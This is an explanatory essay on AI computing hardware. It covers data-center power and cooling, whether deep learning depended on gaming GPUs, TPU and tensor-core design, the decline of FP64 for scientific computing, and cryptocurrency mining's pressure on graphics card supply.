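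The cables, switchgear and pipes inside the data center also have to change, though the grid connection stays the same. A hall with 10 megawatts for computers could supply about 1,670 racks drawing 6 kilowatts each, but only 83 drawing 120 kilowatts. According to McKinsey's *Beyond compute*, power equipment accounts for 35 to 40 percent of data center spending excluding computers, and cooling equipment for 12 to 18 percent. Some owners have converted cryptocurrency mines to AI, and these sites also had the power before they had the cooling.

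### Could a limit on AI sites spare web services?

The largest new training sites are now easy to tell from a site built for web search. Judging by the use of liquid cooling, many others hold AI racks among mostly ordinary ones. The Uptime Institute, which researches data centers, surveyed 964 people in the industry in early 2024 and presented the results at Datacenter Forum. Only 22 percent said their organizations used direct liquid cooling. Of those, 47 percent had it in some racks and nearly half had it in only a few servers.

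Web services also increasingly run on AI chips. Parthasarathy Ranganathan of Google said in October 2025 that the company's internal use of AI accelerators had grown 15-fold in 12 to 18 months, DIGITIMES reported. His colleague Amin Vahdat told Latitude Media in 2026 that as Google shifts from training models to running them, it can use smaller sites in more places. These sites resemble general cloud data centers much more than training campuses do.

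A limit on AI data centers could be based on a site's total power, the power of its racks or its use. Total power is the easiest to check, but it is a poor way to distinguish AI data centers from others because some data-center buildings exceeded 100 megawatts as early as 2018. Some politicians and campaigners have proposed moratoriums on all new data centers, which would not distinguish between the two.

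Rack power better separates AI hardware from web servers, whose racks rarely need more than 20 kilowatts, but a rule based on it would also cover scientific supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, draws about 21 megawatts in 74 cabinets, or roughly 280 kilowatts each. AI companies could also partly avoid such a rule by spreading servers over more racks and accepting slower links between them. A server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts and can run on air cooling.

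A limit on large-scale training, enforced by counting accelerators connected by fast links, would barely affect search, mail and shopping, which were developed on low-power racks of CPUs. These services might benefit, because AI sites compete with them for grid connections, transformers and generators. A limit on all AI computing would affect web services directly. In 2018, Barroso and colleagues listed language translation among the web services that depend on very large models. A cloud company that could not build new AI sites would also have reason to put accelerators in its general-purpose data centers, leaving less room for its other customers.

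## Would deep learning have come later without these markets?

By 2012, deep learning ran on chips, software libraries and data centers that gamers, scientists and web companies had paid for. That does not prove deep learning would have come later without these markets. Hooker makes the best-known argument that luck determined when it succeeded. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if its rivals are just as good.

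Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks date from 1982, and by 1989 researchers were training them with backpropagation. Most of the field still took decades to accept neural networks. She blames unsuitable hardware for much of that delay and says GPUs ended it through a "hardware fluke", since they were not designed for neural networks.

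Hooker gives no date for a world without GPUs, and she grants that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her argument implies a long delay only if four things are true:

1. A shortage of computing power held neural networks back until about 2012.
2. Gaming GPUs made that computing much cheaper than CPUs did.
3. No other market would have produced a comparable chip.
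4. Nobody would have paid the higher price of training on CPUs.

### Was computing the limit?

Researchers at the time felt short of computing power. GPU memory and training time limited AlexNet's size, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) cites a complaint from 2009 that neural networks were still too slow for large-scale applications.

But the breakthrough needed more than computing power. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the hardware account "obviously an incomplete explanation" because many other innovations contributed. One was data. ImageNet came out only in 2009 and drew little attention at first, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which considers both ImageNet and CUDA indispensable to AlexNet. A researcher with AlexNet's two cards in 2005 would have had no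 dataset comparable to ImageNet to train on. On the MNIST digits, older methods already misread only about 40 of 10,000 images, which left no room for a dramatic improvement.

ImageNet depended on other markets too. Its pictures came from the web, and its creators used Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks to hire people to label them. But ImageNet would still have been available from 2009 without gaming GPUs, so the main shortage from then on would have been computing power.

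New training methods also mattered, and cheap hardware helped researchers find them. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that researchers could find the right methods only through many failed experiments. With those methods, someone could have built an impressive neural network on a supercomputer years before 2012, but nobody would have given researchers a supercomputer for the failed experiments. On this account, the cost of each experiment mattered more than the cost of a single successful run.

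### The Intel critique

How much GPUs reduced that cost is disputed. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, 2010) examined claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. It compared Nvidia's GTX 280 with Intel's four-core Core i7-960 on 14 common calculations, using well-tuned code on both. The chips had sold for similar prices when new, about $650 and $560. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. The table gives five of the 14 results.

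| Calculation | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 | GPU speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying full matrices | 94 billion FLOP/s | 364 billion FLOP/s | 3.9 |
| Sliding a filter over an image | 1,250 million pixels/s | 3,500 million pixels/s | 2.8 |
| Multiplying a mostly zero matrix by a vector | 4.9 billion FLOP/s | 9.1 billion FLOP/s | 1.9 |
| Detecting collisions between objects | 67 frames/s | 1,020 frames/s | 15 |
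| Sorting | 250 million items/s | 198 million items/s | 0.8 |

The top two rows are closest to the work a neural network does. Lee and colleagues at Intel attributed the larger speedups in other studies partly to unequal comparisons. Some studies had compared a fast GPU with a laptop CPU, and many had compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. Their own measurements left out the time needed to send data to the graphics card, which favored the GPU.

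With well-arranged code, the Core i7 multiplied matrices at 92 percent of its peak speed of 102 billion FLOP/s, so memory hardly slowed it down. It was slower than the GPU because it had less arithmetic capacity. This weakens one part of Hooker's explanation, which is that CPUs were badly suited to multiplying matrices because they had to wait for memory.

Intel was defending its own product. Nvidia replied that Intel had tested an older GPU, probably with poorly optimized code, and that ten real programs had become at least 100 times as fast on GPUs (Feldman, 2010, *GPU Computing II*). Feldman also described a Georgia Tech study in which a GPU only matched one or two quad-core CPUs. That study, partly funded by Intel, tested scientific calculations with irregular memory access, which suit GPUs much less well than neural networks do.

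In lecture slides on GPU architecture, the computer scientist Black-Schaffer judged the Intel study quite honest. His slides also show why its average may understate the lead of newer cards over CPUs. AMD's Radeon 5870, a gaming card from 2009, had a peak speed of 2,720 billion FLOP/s, about 26 times that of a top Intel quad-core chip. Programs rarely reach peak speed, so the gap in practice was smaller.

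The roughly 70-fold speedups that Raina and colleagues measured on their largest layers are harder to defend as a comparison of hardware. The GTX 280's peak was 933 billion FLOP/s, only about 18 times the 51 billion or so that a dual-core CPU like theirs could reach. In the 70-fold cases, the CPU must have been running at about a quarter of its peak or less. Better code might have recovered some of the lost speed, and researchers without GPUs would have had a strong reason to write it.

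Even a modest gap would have been painful. AlexNet's training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the speed Intel measured for matrix multiplication, one Core i7-960 would have needed

4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (94 × 10⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

If the program had reached only a third of the CPU's peak speed, as it did on the GPUs, the run would have taken about 160 days, compared with five to six days on Krizhevsky's two cards. In the year he spent adjusting and retraining, a single CPU could have completed between two and six runs instead of about 65.

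### Other chips and richer buyers

Comparable chips from outside gaming are hard to find. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell, a highly parallel processor of the mid-2000s, mainly for the PlayStation 3. The British company ClearSpeed sold accelerator boards for scientific computing but never found a mass market. Intel's Xeon Phi, a many-core processor that went on sale in 2012, grew out of a canceled graphics chip.

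The US government had tried to pay for such hardware itself. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* reviews a history of DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which from 1983 spent a decade on chips, supercomputers and AI. The program's results were mixed, perhaps because it came too early. Computers of the 1980s were so slow that these results are weak evidence of what a similar program could have done in 2005.

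Ordinary CPUs were the most likely substitute for gaming GPUs, since they were also gaining parallel arithmetic units. Intel's desktop chips of 2011 could do the same operation on eight 32-bit numbers at once, twice as many as before. The GTX 580, the GPU used to train AlexNet, still had about seven times the peak speed of a four-core chip from that year. Gaming supplied a better chip than any other market did, but CPUs were a usable alternative.

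The weakest of the four premises is that nobody would have paid more. Google trained its billion-weight network on 16,000 CPU cores before AlexNet existed. If each core had sustained 1 percent of a Core i7 core's speed at matrix multiplication, they could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about a day and a half. Google also had a commercial reason to continue because it wanted better speech recognition. Without GPUs, it would have had even more reason to develop the TPU, and with its own data centers to supply, it would have been the large buyer that neural chips lacked in the 1990s.

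However, Google's project doesn't clearly show what would have happened without gaming cards. Andrew Ng co-wrote both the 2009 paper on training with a GTX 280 and the paper on the 16,000-core run, and his results on the gaming card may have encouraged the larger project.

A university could have afforded the CPUs, but the results would have come slowly. Krizhevsky's 65 runs would have kept 10 to 30 Core i7 computers busy for a year. At $1,000 each, the computers would have cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with about $1,000 for his two graphics cards. Each run would have taken two to five months, so he could hardly have used one to plan the next. Splitting a run across many computers would have been faster, but it required fast links and software that few laboratories had.

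### From a speedup to a delay

A speedup can be converted into years of waiting. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and that researchers' budgets stay the same. If a GPU is *S* times as fast as a CPU of the same price, CPUs reach the GPU's speed after

delay = 2 × log₂ *S* years

The same formula gave how long a neural chip's lead lasted in the 1990s, but the doubling time here is two years. At that rate, losing a tenfold speedup would mean a delay of 6.6 years. The last two columns show the delay if the budget also rises.

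| Speedup | Same budget | 4 times the budget | 10 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Intel's average) | 2.6 years | none | none |
| 10 | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | none |
| 70 (Raina and colleagues' largest layers) | 12.3 years | 8.3 years | 5.6 years |

A larger budget shortens the delay because researchers can buy more processors instead of waiting for better ones. Buying four times as many provides the same gain as two doublings in performance, which take four years, if the program can spread its work over all of them.

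Budgets rose sharply once deep learning had been shown to work. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that the computing used to train machine-learning models doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward. At the faster rate, a tenfold gap closes in 1.7 years and a 70-fold gap in about three. But most of that money came after the early successes, so it might not have been available to produce the first one.

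These figures depend heavily on the doubling time and are not forecasts. A tenfold gap takes ten years to close if price-performance doubles every three years, but only five if it doubles every 18 months. The figures also assume that the field needed a network exactly like AlexNet. A single AlexNet network beat the 2012 runner-up by 8 percentage points, so a smaller, cheaper one might have won by less and still persuaded people.

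Better methods could also have made up for some of the missing hardware. In one test, the simpler neuron formula that Krizhevsky and colleagues used made training six times faster, about as much as five years of hardware progress would. It works on a CPU too. But slower experiments would have delayed the discovery of such methods. An estimate that counts only the time until CPUs become fast enough misses both effects.

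Comparisons using tuned code suggest that GPUs trained networks like AlexNet 4 to 10 times faster than CPUs, which implies a delay of four to seven years at a fixed budget. Google's spending suggests the delay could have been shorter. The 12-year figure assumes that people would have kept using a slow CPU program for a decade without improving it or spending more.

### The case that cheaper transistors set the date

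Some researchers think deep learning would have arrived at about the same time without these markets, because transistors kept getting cheaper. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in 1976. According to Albanie's *Reflections on 2025*, Moravec estimated that Stanford's computers were more than a million times slower than the human optic nerve, and he blamed this gap for AI's disappointing progress. In 1998 he wrote that AI improves about as fast as the hardware available to its researchers, and he predicted affordable machines with the power of a human brain by the 2020s. According to Gwern, estimates of this kind implied that computing would be cheap enough for the first small prototypes in the 2010s, when AlexNet appeared.

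Jeff Dean of Google takes a similar view in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). Many of the key ideas existed by the 1990s, he writes, but computers needed two more decades of Moore's law to train networks on realistic problems. Dean had written about training neural networks on parallel computers in 1990. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* generalizes the point, arguing, in Albanie's summary, that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge. Gwern goes furthest and argues that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s under any circumstances, even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s, because no computer could have made much use of it.

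*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reports that hardware improved about 50,000-fold in the decades after the 1960s and that GPUs had added a further gain of more than 35-fold by 2012. Those gains are about 15.6 and 5.1 doublings, so GPUs supplied roughly a quarter of all the doublings. The true share may be smaller, since the 35-fold figure comes from comparing particular programs.

Moravec's own history shows why transistor prices alone cannot determine when deep learning would have arrived, though. From about 1960 to 1990, the typical AI researcher's computer stayed at about one million instructions per second. Faster machines existed, but funding was spread over a growing number of researchers. Progress therefore depended on what an individual could afford. Gamers helped most by making powerful hardware affordable to individuals, so that a student in 2010 could buy computing power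 that would otherwise have taken a laboratory grant.

The apparent success of Moravec's forecast also does not show whether deep learning would have come later without gaming cards. Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power when each generation of CPUs ran faster than the last. After clock speeds stalled, GPUs supplied much of the further growth for matrix arithmetic.

### Did the hardware also choose the kind of AI?

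Hooker argues that hardware affects which ideas win as well as when they win. GPUs are best at multiplying dense matrices, in which most numbers are not zero. A sparse network, in which most weights are zero, needs less arithmetic, but its program must track where the nonzero weights are and fetch them from scattered places in memory.

In the Intel measurements, the GTX 280 handled sparse matrices at 9.1 billion FLOP/s and dense ones at 364 billion, 40 times as fast. A network with 90 percent of its weights at zero needs only a tenth of the arithmetic, but on this GPU it would take four times as long as a dense one. On the CPU, dense matrices ran 19 times as fast as sparse ones, so the sparse network would take about twice as long. These figures overstate the penalty, because the sparse test used one vector at a time and could not reuse the weights for a batch. Still, CPUs already ran dense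 matrices faster, and GPUs widened the gap.

Researchers adapted their networks to suit the hardware, as Coates and colleagues did to use fast dense-matrix code. Hooker gives the example of the capsule network, a design for recognizing objects from different angles. Two researchers reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better than ordinary ones on hardware that suited them.

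GPUs also helped methods that competed with neural networks. Support vector machines, a leading method of the 2000s, classify new examples by comparing them with stored ones and also rely on dense arithmetic. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro, who later co-wrote the 16-server paper, published a GPU program for training them. GPUs alone therefore can't explain why neural networks beat support vector machines.

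The case for hardware's influence is stronger for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier recurrent networks processed text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the previous one. In training, a Transformer processes all the words of a passage together, mostly by multiplying dense matrices. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that GPUs made the Transformer the easiest design to pursue and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. It is a position paper by one independent researcher and does not show that a different design would have worked better with equal hardware support.

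*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips tuned for Transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which generate a whole passage at once and then refine it repeatedly. This is a weak example, because most such models use Transformer layers and run on the same chips. Designs that need scattered memory access or many steps that must run in order are at a greater disadvantage.

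Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, partly to create a market for them. Hooker expects future chips to support some neglected techniques, including sparse networks, because companies already agree they are useful. She is less hopeful about ideas with no commercial use yet, since a new chip takes two to three years to develop and pays off only if people still need it for several years afterward.

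## How AI chips grew apart from graphics and scientific processors

By 2013, Google had enough work for neural networks to justify a chip built only for them. It had considered putting GPUs or special chips in its data centers since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run for free on spare servers (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Then Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would require the company to double its data centers.

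Google designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The chip only ran trained networks, a job known as inference. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

The first TPU worked on 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying two of them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and for addition the area falls to one thirty-eighth. The designers also left out the circuits that CPUs and GPUs use to guess what a program will do next, so control took up only 2 percent of the chip. That left room for 65,536 multiply-add units, 25 times as many as on a GPU chip of the time. At 700 million clock cycles per second, their peak rate was

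65,536 × 2 × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

### Inside the systolic array

The units form a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. Engineers call it a systolic array, after the heartbeat, because numbers move one unit further at every clock cycle. A 2 × 2 grid shows how it works. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 5 and 6, and two outputs. The weights from the 5 to the two outputs are 1 and 2, and those from the 6 are 3 and 4. The outputs should be 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. Each row of the grid handles one input, each column produces one output, and every unit already holds its weight.

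1. The 5 enters the top row from the left. The first unit calculates 5 × 1 = 5 and passes the result down.
2. The 5 moves right, and the next unit calculates 5 × 2 = 10 and passes that down. The 6 enters the bottom row, where the first unit adds 6 × 3 = 18 to the 5 from above. The sum, 23, leaves the grid.
3. The 6 moves right, and the last unit adds 6 × 4 = 24 to the 10 from above. The sum, 34, leaves the grid.

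Each example enters the grid one step after the previous one, so a full grid finishes one example per step. The TPU reads each input from on-chip memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

A bigger grid would not always have been faster. One of Google's networks had 600 × 600 weight matrices, which the TPU split into nine tiles and processed in 18 microseconds. A 512 × 512 grid would have needed only four tiles, but each would have held four times as many weights and taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

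### The first TPU against its contemporaries

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel server CPU and one of the two GPUs on Nvidia's K80 card, using six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the GPU was 1.9 times as fast as the CPU and the TPU was 29 times as fast. The TPU matched the GPU at 1.2 times the CPU's speed on one recurrent network, but was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one convolutional network. Counting power for the whole server, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU.

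The GPU did poorly partly because users were waiting for answers, and it works best on large batches, which take time to collect and process. The developers of one network wanted 99 percent of answers returned within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU ran at 37 percent of its best rate and the TPU at 80 percent.

Google ran the comparison itself, and some of its choices put the GPU at a disadvantage. Jouppi and colleagues left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips, which lacked error correction for on-chip memory, and ran the K80 below its top clock speed to save on power and cooling. But they also tested the TPU with the ordinary server memory it was built with, which delivered weights too slowly for four of the six networks to run at full speed. They calculated that the K80's graphics memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, had much faster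 memory and added floating-point units, so it could train networks too.

### Why networks need fewer bits than simulations

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. To convert them to 8 bits, a program multiplies each weight by 127 and rounds to a whole number. A weight of 0.30 becomes 38, which stands for 38 ÷ 127 = 0.299. The rounding error is at most 0.004.

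A network might compute an output by adding 1,000 products, some rounded up and others down. Random rounding errors partly cancel, so their total is only about √1,000, or 32, times a typical error, compared with 1,000 times if they all had the same sign. The network's answer is often a choice, such as the most likely next word, and a small error matters only if two choices are almost tied. Rounding the weights during training can also teach the network to compensate.

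Weight updates need more precision than multiplications because rounding can erase a tiny change, as it did on ATI's Radeon X800 in 2005. Programs therefore multiply in low precision but keep the sums and a master copy of the weights in higher precision.

A simulation has no training process to correct its rounding errors, and the quantity a scientist wants may be a small difference between two large numbers. For example, 32-bit numbers (FP32) near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a computer calculating 1,000,000.3 − 1,000,000.1 stores the two numbers as 1,000,000.3125 and 1,000,000.125. It gets 0.1875 instead of 0.2, an error of 6 percent. With 64-bit numbers (FP64), which are about a ten-billionth apart near a million, the error is negligible. Some methods still give three or four correct digits in FP32, according to *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), but scientists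 usually treat FP64 as the standard because it makes accurate, robust results easier to get.

### Nvidia's two families

Nvidia put matrix hardware into a programmable GPU. Its V100, a data-center chip from 2017, had 640 tensor cores. As Peddie explains, each one multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers in a single operation and produces a 32-bit result. That takes 64 multiply-adds, so at 1.53 billion cycles per second the chip could reach

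640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion FLOP/s

Its ordinary units managed 15.7 trillion in FP32, an eighth as much.

Later tensor cores added shorter number formats, and each roughly doubled the arithmetic rate and halved the memory a network needs. Nvidia introduced 8-bit and 4-bit integers in 2018, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 with its Blackwell generation in 2024. In 2020 it also adopted BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as FP32 with about a third of the precision. An FP4 number can take at most 16 values, so Nvidia's version gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor.

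Nvidia brought tensor cores to gaming cards in 2018, with the first RTX models, and has since designed separate chips for gaming and data centers. Its gaming chips have units for textures and for ray tracing, which calculates how light bounces around a scene. The large data-center chips use that space for matrix arithmetic, and most also use it for FP64. AMD made the same division in 2020. AMD's first data-center design, the MI100, had no hardware for rasterization or display output, according to Peddie.

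The two families also use different memory. A gaming card has graphics memory (GDDR), separate chips spread around the processor on the circuit board. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the maker stacks memory chips on top of one another, connects them with vertical wires and mounts the stack right next to the processor. Short distances leave room for far more wires, so each one can run more slowly:

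- RTX 5090, GDDR7: 512 wires × 28 billion bits per second ÷ 8 = 1.8 terabytes per second
- B200, HBM3e: about 8,200 wires × 8 billion bits per second ÷ 8 = 8.2 terabytes per second

HBM costs much more per gigabyte than the GDDR memory in gaming cards, and games have little use for the extra bandwidth. Games don't need fast links between GPUs either. Nvidia's RTX 3090 gaming card of 2020 had an NVLink connector, but its successors don't have one.

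The table compares a gaming card with a data-center GPU of the same generation and with Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center GPU. The figures come from Nvidia's white paper on its gaming chips and its specifications for HGX and DGX servers, divided by eight where they cover eight GPUs. The Rubin figures are preliminary. Arithmetic rates are in trillions of operations per second and assume matrices with no zeros to skip. The FPS Review reported the gaming card's price. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for the other two, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

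| | RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | B200 (data center, same generation) | Rubin (data center, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.6 | 37 | 33 |
| FP32, ordinary units | 105 | 75 | 130 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 838 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 180 GB HBM3e | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions | 0.13 TB/s, through the PC's expansion slot | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
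| Price | $1,999 at launch | $30,000 to $40,000 (Huang's estimate) | not published |

The gaming card is faster than the B200 at ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which shading mostly uses. The B200 is about 5 times as fast in FP8 and more than 20 times as fast in FP64. At Huang's prices, the gaming card still delivers roughly three times as much FP8 arithmetic and four times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. Buyers of the B200 pay for its large memory and fast links, which let thousands of chips train one network.

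Nvidia's gaming chips run FP64 calculations at 1/64 of their FP32 speed, so the RTX 5090 can do 1.6 trillion FP64 operations per second. The company says it includes the chips' few FP64 units only so that programs containing FP64 code work correctly.

### Scientists and the decline of FP64

Scientific supercomputers use data-center GPUs, and since 2022 those have gained almost no FP64 speed. Rubin performs 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, 1 trillion fewer than the H100 (Gülen 2026, *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing*), but its FP8 rate is about nine times the H100's. Some chips now have very little FP64 speed. Nvidia's B300, a later version of the B200, reaches about 1.3 trillion operations per second, less than the RTX 5090. The FP64 speed of AMD's main AI chip fell from 79 trillion in the MI355X to 5 trillion in the MI455X.

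*Beyond Moore's Law*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, says that chip makers now put AI first, even when this hurts scientific computing. Some 40 researchers, including several from US national laboratories, expect AI's dominance to determine which high-accuracy operations future hardware offers (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*). University computing centers already have to balance AI-centered machines against conventional ones, according to *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026).

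Defenders of the new chips argue that most scientific programs wait for memory anyway, so slower FP64 units would cost them little. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They measured 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks on AMD's MI350-series GPUs and found that memory did limit most of them. But the limit depends on the chip as well as on the program. Rubin can do

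33 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 22 trillion bytes/s = 1.5 FLOP

for each byte it reads. A program that does 1 FLOP per byte waits for memory, and one that does 3 waits for arithmetic. On the MI455X the dividing line is only 0.21. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that about 50 of the 131 pieces would switch from waiting for memory to waiting for arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X. All of them work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia, but this result counts more heavily against AMD's own chip.

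One of the main ways scientists cope is mixed precision, where a program does most of its work in a short format and checks or corrects the result in FP64, as MAGMA's equation solvers do. A program limited by memory bandwidth runs at most twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64, because it moves half as many bytes. Agullo and colleagues recommend using low precision aggressively, provided that the software detects bad results and repeats those calculations in higher precision. They want to judge machines by the energy used per trustworthy answer, because peak speeds are hard to compare when some count 4-bit operations and others 64-bit ones.

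Another way is to store each value as two FP32 numbers, a main part and a correction. In the earlier example, 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125 − 0.0125, and 1,000,000.1 becomes 1,000,000.125 − 0.025. Subtracting the main parts gives 0.1875, subtracting the corrections gives 0.0125, and the two results add up to the correct 0.2. A pair has 48 bits of precision, five fewer than an FP64 number, and covers only the range of FP32. Each addition or multiplication also takes several FP32 operations.

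The fastest substitute uses the tensor cores. Nvidia added it to its cuBLAS matrix library with an update to version 13.0 of its CUDA software. The method, known as the Ozaki scheme, resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a calculator that takes only two digits at a time, split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and combine four small products:

12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

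Multiplying FP64 matrices by cutting each into seven or eight 8-bit slices takes up to 64 small matrix multiplications. A newer version needs only 15 or 16 for full FP64 accuracy. It calculates the remainders the answer would leave after division by numbers such as 255 and 253, then reconstructs the answer from them. For example, 7 × 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9 and 6 when divided by 10, and 56 is the only whole number below 90 with both remainders.

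The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 112 times as fast as FP64 arithmetic, so emulating one FP64 multiplication with sixteen 8-bit multiplications could at best be about 7 times (112 ÷ 16) as fast as doing it natively. Nvidia claims that Rubin can do up to 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second in matrix multiplication, six times the native rate.

Świrydowicz and colleagues found narrower benefits in practice. On the B200, 8-bit integer emulation beat native FP64 only for matrices of about 4,096 × 4,096 or larger. With matrices ten times as wide, it needed 100 to 120 gigabytes of memory instead of 37.5. The emulation was accurate on most tests, including those with matrices that usually magnify errors. It failed when they multiplied some columns of one matrix by large powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers. This scaling should not change the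 product, and native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The emulated results drifted and were badly wrong once the powers exceeded about 2³⁴.

Agullo and colleagues, one of whom works for Nvidia, estimate that large matrix multiplications dominate less than a tenth of scientific computing, so most programs could not use this method of emulating FP64. They also point out that emulated numbers can round differently and cover a smaller range than real FP64, and that nobody yet knows how well division and square roots can be emulated.

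*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues the opposite, that science should rely on emulation and cheap AI hardware instead of native FP64. It says this would save chip area in exchange for more complex software, which AI tools increasingly help to write. The paper concedes that someone still has to verify the error bounds on real scientific data, and the scaling test shows why. Until then, the case for emulation is strong for programs built around large matrix products and weak for the rest.

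Chip makers still serve scientists. AMD has announced the MI430X, a separate chip with full FP64 hardware for scientific machines. In June 2026, Nvidia promoted Rubin's native FP64 and named three new supercomputers that will use it, at the Leibniz center in Germany, Los Alamos and the US Department of Energy's NERSC. A limit on data-center GPUs would therefore affect these laboratories far more directly than it would affect gamers. Special chips for science would be easier to exempt, but their makers would have to recover the design cost from a much smaller market.

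### What the families still have in common

TSMC still makes both the RTX 5090 and the B200 on 4-nanometer production lines, using the same lithography machines. Rubin has moved to a 3-nanometer process that is also used for phone processors. HBM and GDDR are both forms of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron must divide their factories between the two.

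CUDA programs still run on both families, as they did in 2007. A program written on a gaming card may need retuning for a B200's larger memory and faster links, though. Nvidia's FP64 emulation also works on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design as the RTX 5090.

Games now use neural networks too. Nvidia's DLSS software draws each frame at low resolution, and a network running on the tensor cores fills in the missing detail. A game that draws 1920 × 1080 pixels for a 3840 × 2160 screen calculates only a quarter of the pixels shown. DLSS 4, which came out with the RTX 5090 in 2025, uses Transformers for this step. It can also insert up to three generated frames after each drawn one, so the game may calculate only 1 pixel in 16. Nvidia says DLSS has let image quality improve faster than Moore's law. Without tensor cores, gaming cards would lose much of the speed and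 image quality that players now pay for.

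## Cryptocurrency mining and the supply of graphics cards

From 2017 to 2022, gamers and AI researchers had to compete with cryptocurrency miners for graphics cards. A cryptocurrency is digital money without a central bank. The computers in its network keep a shared record of payments. Mining is a contest among these computers to add the next batch of payments, called a block, and collect a reward in new coins.

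### Why Bitcoin left the graphics card

Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, uses a hash function called SHA-256 for its mining contest. The function turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. A miner adds a trial number to the data for the new block, hashes the combination twice and checks whether the final hash is below a target. If it isn't, the miner changes the trial number and tries again, because nobody knows a better method than guessing. If hashes ran from 0 to 999,999 and the target were 100, a miner would need 10,000 tries on average.

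Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin network adjusts the mining difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) reports that the whole network needed only about 7 million tries per second at the start, and 850 billion times as many by July 2017. Miners together earned 1,800 bitcoins a day at that point. A miner with 1 percent of the network's speed earned 18 of them, and would still have earned 18 if everyone had doubled their hardware. Miners kept buying cards as long as the coins were worth more than the cards and electricity, whereas gamers stop buying once their card is fast enough.

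SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and simple logic. Each round depends on the result of the one before, but trial numbers can be tested independently, so a GPU can test many at once. Miners moved through four kinds of hardware in four years.

| Hardware | First used for mining | Example | Million hashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X, overclocked | 33 |
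| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 |
| FPGA, a chip that users can rewire | June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx chips | 860 |
| Single-purpose chip (ASIC) | January 2013 | Bitmain Antminer S9, a later model | 13,500,000 |

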